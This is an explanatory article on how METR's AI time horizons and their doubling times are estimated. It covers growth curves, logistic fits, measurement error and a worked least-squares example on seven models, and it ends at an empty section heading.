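# How the doubling time of AI benchmark results is estimated

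## Doubling times and the benchmark series they are estimated from

The doubling time of an AI benchmark result is how long the best AI systems take to double their result on some measure of capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers order the results of successive models by release date, fit a growth curve to them, and express the curve's steepness as a doubling time in days or months.

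The most widely used doubling-time estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) put the doubling time of this horizon at about seven months. The current estimate is about 3.6 months, from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

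A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in one year and 100-fold in two. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The strongest model in their data, OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, about six and a half doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take until early 2029 at seven months each, but only until the spring of 2027 at 3.6 months each.

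The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors poring over METR's chart, and AI companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the curve keeps climbing. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown of AI development. They also point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, whereas Moore's law, to which journalists like to compare the chart, describes the density of components on computer chips, which can be counted. The doubling time is a second estimate, computed from a handful of time horizons, and it depends on which tasks the testers chose, which models they included and which start date they used. The March 2025 and November 2026 figures differ in all of these respects, so readers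 need to know how the figures were estimated to judge how much of the change lies in AI itself.

### Exponential growth and base-2 logarithms

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Suppose the best model on some day has a horizon of 10 minutes, the best model 200 days later has 20 minutes, and after 400 and 600 days the horizons are 40 and 80 minutes. The additions get bigger (10, then 20, then 40 minutes) while the ratio stays at two. The doubling time is 200 days. If D stands for the doubling time and y₀ for the value at the start, the value after t days is

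y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D).

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one has to raise 2 to get that number, so that the logarithm of 8 is 3 and the logarithm of 16 is 4. Doubling a number always adds exactly one to its base-2 logarithm. In the example the logarithms of the four horizons are 3.32, 4.32, 5.32 and 6.32, evenly spaced, and the curve has become a straight line:

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/D.

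The slope of this line is 1/D, here 0.005 doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. A logarithm to another base would give a straight line as well. Base 2 is convenient because its slope counts doublings directly. With only two observations, y₁ on day t₁ and y₂ on day t₂, no fitting is necessary:

D = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(y₂/y₁).

AI results need not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If they bend, the doubling time is an average over a changing pace and may not describe any particular moment well. For horizons between 2019 and March 2025, the straight line fitted well. On its web page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that exponential growth fitted much better than either linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential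 pattern cannot be an artifact of dates built into the method, because each horizon is calculated without using the model's release date.

### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on software tasks, then has the model attempt each task several times. The model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

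The tasks range from seconds to many hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour job speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies. Another task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also 56 minutes, so the model's predicted chance of completing a task of this length from METR's collection was 50%.

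The horizon is measured in the time tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. AI agents typically take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was first estimated at two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from experienced professionals who start each task without background, as a new hire or an outside contractor would. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

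### Which measures can have a doubling time

Durations have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one is twice as long as another. The same is true of time horizons, which METR expresses in human working time. A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, so it can keep doubling, but the supply of long tasks limits what testers can measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task set it used in the spring of 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from that period.

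Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it adds the same constant to every logarithm, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time is therefore the same whether horizons are measured in minutes or hours, and it would be the same if all the human times were too long by a factor of three. For example, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but its doubling time was 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, got a similar result by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between one person and the next changed the horizons by a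 factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

Errors that grow or shrink with task length, however, distort the doubling time. If the recorded human times are too short for the easy tasks and about right for the hard ones, the early models' horizons come out too low and growth looks too fast. Kwa and colleagues suspect this kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software projects. Its results give a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the models of 2024 on METR's own tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be off if more able people took on the harder tasks, but no one can test this with METR's public data.

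A percentage score has a true zero but cannot exceed 100. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The score has doubled once and could double again to 92%, but a third doubling is impossible. Near the ceiling, the percentage also understates progress, because a rise from 90% to 99% increases the score by only a tenth even though it cuts failures by 90%. Odds, which are successes divided by failures, have no upper limit. In OpenAI's case they rose from 0.30 to 0.85 and could keep doubling indefinitely. However, few readers think in odds, and a benchmark whose tasks a model nearly always solves contains little information about further doublings.

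Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why ordinary benchmarks yield no long trend line. Models soon reach the top of each benchmark, researchers then write a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable. METR addressed this by placing tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time they take humans.

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks statistically. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this and gives each model a score in points. According to iXBT's article, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Points per year are the proper unit here because the index's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. If a hypothetical index rises from 150 to 164 in a year, treating the rise as exponential growth gives a doubling time of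 nearly eight years. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the differences between models unchanged, but the same year's rise is now from 50 to 64, which gives a doubling time of less than three years.

One can still convert index points into doublings of another measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had measured. At 14 points a year, this comes to 2.8 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 4.3 months. However, this doubling time applies to the 80% horizon, and its accuracy depends on the rule, which nobody has checked on models outside METR's sample.

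Naam cites the rule to attack such extrapolations. In his analysis of OpenAI's internal figures, the task length at which its agents succeed 80% of the time was about 16 minutes, one thirty-third of what the rule predicts, and it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. The shorter task length need not affect a doubling time, but the slower growth does. OpenAI warns, however, that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they moved on to harder work, the success rates would understate progress. Whether or not the slowdown is real, a doubling time applies only to a particular series of measurements on particular tasks, not to AI in general.

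Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that saying progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which each step always represents the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Evidence from Nguyen and Fithian suggests that this includes human time. They re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon's doubling time still describes how quickly task length grows, but equal numbers of doublings may represent unequal gains in ability, and a period of fast doubling may partly reflect a range of the scale where difficulty rises slowly.

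### Four terms from statistics

Real results never lie exactly on a line. A regression line is the straight line that fits a set of points best, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. To estimate a doubling time, the horizontal axis shows the release dates and the vertical axis shows the base-2 logarithms of the results, so the slope is the estimated number of doublings per day.

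The slope would have been somewhat different with different tasks or a second run of the same models. Its standard error is the typical size of this random error. For example, a slope of 0.005 doublings per day with a standard error of 0.0005 is typically off by about a tenth of its value. The standard error does not account for mistakes that push all the data in the same direction.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the whole study were repeated many times, about 95 out of 100 of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. The percentage describes the procedure, not the probability that one particular range is right. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

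They obtained that interval with a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the error. They drew a new dataset from the existing one, with replacement, so that some items appeared more than once and others not at all, and repeated the full calculation on it. They did this 10,000 times, and the spread of the answers indicates how much the result depends on which items happened to be in the data.

### Seven models in two versions

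These steps are easier to follow on a dataset small enough to check by hand. In January 2026, METR replaced its first task set, TH1 (170 tasks), with a revised and larger one, TH1.1 (228 tasks). It published a comparison table of twelve models, seven of which have a horizon under both task sets. Four of the seven are from OpenAI (o3, GPT-5 and the two versions of GPT-4, whose four-digit suffixes give their month and day of release), and three are Claude models from Anthropic.

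| Model | Release date | Days since 14 March 2023 | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 138 | 214 |
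| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 289 | 320 |

These seven rows are a teaching subset. METR's fits use more models. It had horizons for 33 models under TH1 (17 of which it counted as state of the art) and for 14 under TH1.1 (11 of which it did). Doubling times estimated from the seven rows will therefore differ from the ones METR published. The values date from January 2026, before METR corrected its measurements in March.

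The subset contains two models from 2023 and five from 2025, with a gap of 476 days between the groups. The pace over the whole period therefore depends heavily on the two early models, which have horizons of a few minutes. The new task set also lowered the estimated horizon of one of these, GPT-4 1106, by 57%, while it raised the estimates for all five later models.

The doubling time from the two-point formula depends on which observations are used. From the first model to the last, the TH1 horizon grew 54-fold, which is 5.74 doublings in 986 days, or one every 172 days. The TH1.1 values for the same two models give 151 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the last model, Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 115 days under TH1 and 113 under TH1.1. The two GPT-4 versions give about a year under TH1 and 16 years under TH1.1, because their TH1.1 horizons, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, are almost equal.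 The horizon fell between o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were released 36 days apart, so the formula gives a negative doubling time for that pair. A regression line doesn't require choosing a pair, since all seven models contribute to its slope.

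## How each model's time horizon is measured and how wrong it may be

METR estimates each horizon in the table above from many attempts at tasks, but a regression treats the estimates as exact. A model tested on TH1.1 typically makes eight attempts at each of 228 tasks, about 1,800 in all.

### From attempts to a horizon

METR first times people doing tasks. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. Most of the tasks came from HCAST, whose software tasks take people one minute to 30 hours. Seven harder ones came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning research problems METR rates at eight hours each. Another 66 single-step tasks, called SWAA, take 1 to 30 seconds each and make it possible to measure models from before 2023.

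A task's human time is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the human time is two hours. For some tasks METR has no usable human attempt, often because nobody succeeded, so an expert estimates the time instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have times estimated this way.

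The model then works on the same tasks alone, and a program scores each result as a pass or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets the passing threshold at human level. For HCAST tasks, this threshold is the target score the human testers were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score people achieved in seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

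p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is a task's human time and p is the model's predicted chance of passing it. For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

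The tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so the tasks are not all independent evidence. METR therefore gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a task that stands alone, instead of 16 times as much.

Claude Opus 4.5 can serve as an example. On TH1 its 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

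t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% this becomes 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.58. With these values, the curve predicts that the model passes 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 26% of 30-hour tasks. This slow decline is the main reason single horizons are so uncertain.

### The interval around a single horizon

On TH1.1, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly 3 to 12 hours. METR computes these intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts.

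With a β of 0.58, the predicted success rate near the 50% point drops by only about ten percentage points each time task length doubles. If a slightly different set of tasks had given a pass rate of 60% instead of 50% at 289 minutes, the estimated horizon would have doubled. Such a difference can easily arise by chance. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours in the data METR was using in 2025, so a single task changes the pass rate in that range by seven percentage points.

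Only adding more tasks would narrow the interval much, because repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, whereas METR's curves would imply about 60% if all attempts were independent. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little to what the first seven showed.

The interval widens further when a model passes nearly every task. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Once the model passes most of the longest tasks too, many curves fit the results about equally well, and they cross 50% at very different lengths beyond the tested range. METR can still set a lower bound on the horizon from the passes, but it has too few failures to set an upper bound.

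Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Its interval runs from 5.3 hours, a little less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, which is five and a half times the estimate and more than double the length of the longest task in TH1.1. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR currently estimates. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra, who also works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses.

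Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger Anthropic model, then reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. That is the longest time horizon METR can measure reliably with TH1.1.

The remedy is to add longer tasks. TH1.1 began to do this, since most of the tasks in TH1 had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This seems to have helped. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours on TH1, which METR attributed to limited data, and 12 hours on TH1.1. However, timing people on much longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million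 dollars.

TH2, the task set of November 2026, extends the range further. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original set. This let Kinniment and colleagues measure horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks whose answers a program can check. METR also included open-ended work, on which the models did worse. In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The 27-hour figure shouldn't be applied to open-ended work.

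### Which errors reach the doubling time

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged, so a wide interval around each horizon does not by itself make the doubling time equally uncertain.

An error that depends on task length does change the slope. In a simple case, the measured horizon is c × h^γ, where h is the true horizon, c is a constant factor and γ is a number somewhat above or below one. Its logarithm is

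log₂ c + γ × log₂ h.

The measured slope is then γ times the true slope, and the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by γ. The constant c affects neither. Since newer models have longer horizons, an error that varies with task length also varies with release date, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

The TH1.1 horizons of GPT-4 0314 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first and last models in the seven-model table, give a doubling time of 151 days. If GPT-4 0314's true horizon were twice as long as measured and Claude Opus 4.5's were unchanged, the doubling time would be 179 days.

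Kwa and colleagues argue that most of the error in the horizons shifts the estimates for all models together, so they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI models, and a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's estimate. In support, they found that the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73. The argument works best when the sampled tasks are unusually easy or hard to a similar degree at all task lengths. A set with unusually easy eight-hour tasks and typical five-minute tasks would mainly raise the horizons of recent models.

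One large but disputed error seems to affect all the models' horizons. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR's curve gives the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length. The average success rate across tasks of that length is lower, because the much harder tasks lower it by more than the easier ones raise it. Yet Moss finds that correcting this would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it would shift all the horizons by a similar factor.

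### Wrong times on easy tasks: SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the error is not shared. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues compared these estimates with the times their own contractors took. For the easiest tasks, the annotators' estimate was 3.9 minutes, but the contractors took 32.9 minutes.

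A gap in this direction is unsurprising, because a newcomer has to find the right place in unfamiliar code before making even a one-line repair. On a set of METR's own software repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Getting oriented takes up most of the time on a small repair and a much smaller share on a large one, so the annotators' times are furthest off for easy repairs, where they affect the weaker models' time horizons.

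This error is roughly large enough to explain the gap between the two doubling times mentioned earlier, about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks. Over one year, those doubling times lead to horizons that differ by a factor of about six, and the error on the easiest tasks is more than eightfold. The comparison shows that a doubling time can be off by a factor of two when the human times are wrong at one end of the scale. It doesn't prove that the annotators' times account for the whole gap, because progress may really have been faster on repairs to public software than on METR's mixture of tasks.

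### Errors in METR's human times

METR's own human times are far from exact, though most come from measurements. In a March 2026 research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's estimated true time. Where METR relied on an expert's estimate, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

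Random errors of this size partly cancel over many tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from 29 November 2026, they widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, while the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

One of these variants adjusts for people's failed attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, so someone who works on a task for ten hours and gives up doesn't lengthen its human time. Failures are much more common on long tasks. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%, which would change the trend little. Even if the oldest model had gained 28% and the newest 47%, the difference would be only a fifth of a doubling, out of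 the six and a half between GPT-4 0314 and Claude Opus 4.5.

More skilled people may have done the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short by the standard of the people who did the short ones, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. For example, if the people who did the tasks of several hours worked twice as fast as those who did the tasks of a few minutes, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 should be 640 minutes, and the doubling time since GPT-4 0314 would fall from 151 to 131 days. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

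### Choices that affect mainly the newest models

The March note also tested how much the horizons depend on METR's statistical choices. It gives the following ranges for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Random errors in human times | About 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
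| Limiting all human times to eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

METR's published intervals include only the uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which METR considers the most important. The alternative choices mostly give results within those intervals, but they tend to lower the estimates, especially for the newest models, which would lengthen the estimated doubling time.

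The shape of the curve can distort a model's time horizon when the model fails a few easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few seconds or minutes. Models do occasionally fail such tasks, and a few failures are enough to make the whole fitted curve shallower, so that it crosses 50% at a greater length. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) had noted a similar effect in January. Better results on tasks that a model rarely passes can lower its 80% horizon, because the curve has just two adjustable numbers.

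The change to the short tasks substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Claude Opus 4.6. Older models have many tasks on both sides of their 50% point, and these constrain the curve. METR also tried a version in which all models share the same β, and it predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any of the alternatives.

Random errors in the human times cause a similar bias at the top of the range. The longest recorded times probably include many that are too high, just as the highest scores in an exam include many lucky ones. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to error-free times. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Adding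 as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

If such a correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 30%, from 320 to 224 minutes, and left the other six models unchanged, the doubling time since GPT-4 0314 would rise from 151 to 164 days. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, would rise from 113 to 144 days. The same error changes the estimate more over a shorter period because it is spread over fewer doublings.

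The 40% drop in Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon when public tasks are excluded comes almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench problems, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. A few tasks can therefore determine the horizon of a model near the top of the range. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the results genuine.

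### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

For older models, the weak point is the assumption that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time their human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on TH1.1. Their version predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than METR's shared-β version did, on all twelve measures. From the curve, they found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

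In that stretch, a model's success rate hardly depends on task length, so a small change in its results can change its horizon a lot. Estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Both GPT-4 versions in the seven-model table belong to this group. The flat stretch may help explain why the horizon of GPT-4 1106 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed the task set. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The error therefore varies with release date, and it affects the early points that most influence a doubling time measured since 2023.

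Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). By assuming a straight line, METR may in effect be measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. The steady rise on its chart would then be real, but between 2 and 30 minutes, each doubling on the chart would mean that the length of task a model can complete had more than doubled. Nguyen and Fithian warn that new tasks longer than 30 hours could produce another stretch where the relationship is unusually flat or steep.

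## Fitting a line to the logarithms of a few observations

Kwa and colleagues fit their line by ordinary least squares and date each model by the day its developer first announced it. The calculation needs only two columns of numbers, so anyone can repeat it for the seven models with a pocket calculator.

### The least-squares line

The fit assumes that

log₂ h = a + b × t + e.

Here h is a model's horizon in minutes and t is its release date, counted in days from 14 March 2023. The constant a is the line's height on that day, and b is the slope, in doublings per day. The last term, e, is the model's deviation from the trend, which includes both error in measuring the horizon and any real lead or lag.

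If y stands for log₂ h, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages of t and y, the values that minimize the sum of squared deviations are

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² and a = ȳ − b × t̄.

The slope is right on average only if the true trend is straight and the deviations from it are unrelated to the release date. The human times for SWE-bench Verified violate the second condition because they are too short for the easy tasks.

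The dates must also be right, though small errors matter little over several years. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest versions still available and kept the original release dates. They also tried estimated training dates instead of release dates, and the trend changed little. If every developer waits equally long between training and release, switching between these dates moves the line sideways without changing its slope.

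### The seven models by hand

The average release date of the seven models is day 625.3, in late November 2024, and the average of their TH1.1 logarithms is 5.60. GPT-4 0314 came out 625.3 days before the average date, and its logarithm, 1.81, is 3.79 below the average. The product of these two differences is 2,372. Adding up the products for all seven models gives 5,744, and adding up the squared differences in days gives 792,683. The slope is therefore

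b = 5,744 / 792,683 = 0.00725 doublings per day,

and the doubling time is 138 days. METR's own fit to the 11 models it counted as state of the art under TH1.1 gives 131 days.

The constant a is 1.07, so the line starts at 2.1 minutes in March 2023. It reaches 297 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, close to the measured 320. The last column of the table below shows how many doublings each model lies above or below the line.

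| Model | Days from average date | log₂ of horizon | Height of line | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −625.3 | 1.81 | 1.07 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 1106 | −388.3 | 1.85 | 2.79 | −0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +87.7 | 5.91 | 6.24 | −0.33 |
| o3 | +138.7 | 6.92 | 6.61 | +0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +174.7 | 6.66 | 6.87 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 | +251.7 | 7.74 | 7.42 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +360.7 | 8.32 | 8.21 | +0.11 |

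### The standard error of the slope

The deviations show how far off the slope might be by chance. Their squares add up to 1.79. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives the residual scatter, s = 0.60 doublings, so a typical horizon is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.5. The divisor is five because two adjustable numbers in the line are chosen to bring it as close as possible to the seven points. A line fitted to only two points would pass through both exactly, and the deviations would contain no information about the error.

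The standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(t − t̄)² = 0.598 / 890 = 0.00067 doublings per day,

or about 9% of the slope. It shrinks when the points lie closer to the line and when the release dates are further apart. The five models from 2025 illustrate the second effect. Fitted without the two GPT-4 versions, they scatter only half as much around their own line (0.31 doublings), but they all came out within nine months, so the standard error is 0.0014, twice as large as for all seven.

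The formula also assumes that the deviations are of similar size at all dates and independent of each other. The first assumption looks doubtful here, because the two GPT-4 versions account for 80% of the sum of squares, while all five later models lie within a third of a doubling of the line. Both GPT-4 horizons fall in or near the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, so we would expect larger deviations for them. But two models from 2023 are too few to distinguish this explanation from chance.

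### The t multiplier

With plenty of data, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This is too narrow for seven models, because the scatter of 0.60 is itself estimated from very few deviations. If the points happen to lie unusually close to the line, the estimated scatter is too small, and so is the standard error. Student's t distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, assuming the deviations follow a normal distribution. The multiplier depends on the number of points minus the two fitted parameters.

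| Number of models | Multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 3.18 |
| 7 | 2.57 |
| 11 | 2.26 |
| 17 | 2.13 |
| Very many | 1.96 |

For the seven models, the 95% interval for the slope is 0.00725 ± 2.57 × 0.00067, or 0.0055 to 0.0090 doublings per day. Using 1.96 instead of 2.57 would give 0.0059 to 0.0086, an interval that would contain the true slope only about 89% of the time. With three models, the same mistake would lower this to 70%.

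The fit to the five models of 2025 has both a larger standard error and a larger multiplier than the fit to all seven, so its interval, 0.0039 to 0.0131, is 2.7 times as wide. METR's own fits use 11 or 17 models, enough that the multiplier is not a serious concern.

### Leverage

The seven models do not have equal influence on the slope. A point far from the average date can tilt the line, while one near the average date can only push it up or down. Statisticians call this potential influence leverage:

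leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where n is the number of points. It says how far the line moves at a model's release date when that model's own value moves by one. The leverages always add up to two, one for each fitted parameter, so the average among seven models is 0.29. For GPT-4 0314 it is 0.64. If METR had measured its horizon as one doubling longer, the line would have risen by 0.64 doublings at that date.

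A model's leverage depends only on the dates. Its effect on the result also depends on how far it lies from the line, and the simplest way to measure that effect is to leave the model out and repeat the fit.

| Model left out | Its leverage | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 0.64 | 113 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 0.33 | 153 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.17 | 139 |
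| Claude Opus 4 | 0.18 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 141 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 139 |

Removing any one of the 2025 models changes the doubling time by at most three days. Removing the first GPT-4 shortens it by 25 days, because that model lies above the line at the far left and makes the slope shallower. The second GPT-4 lies below the line, so removing it lengthens the doubling time. The estimate of 138 days therefore reflects the opposing effects of two old models that have almost the same horizon but were released eight months apart. Removing Claude Opus 4.5 changes the estimate very little despite its leverage of 0.31, because it lies close to the line fitted to the other six models.

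METR's longer series also has a point with high leverage. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates of METR's state-of-the-art models, and among the twelve up to o3, GPT-2, released in February 2019, has a leverage of 0.53. Its measured horizon was two seconds. METR argues that the slope would be much the same if the true figure were half a second or three seconds, and the leverage formula roughly supports this. Half a second would change the estimated doubling time from 207 days to about 186, and three seconds would change it to about 214. Both are well within the interval of 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues reported. A sixfold uncertainty about one model is tolerable when the series covers nearly twelve doublings, but it would not be over the six and a half doublings of the seven-model table.

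### Weighting the more certain horizons

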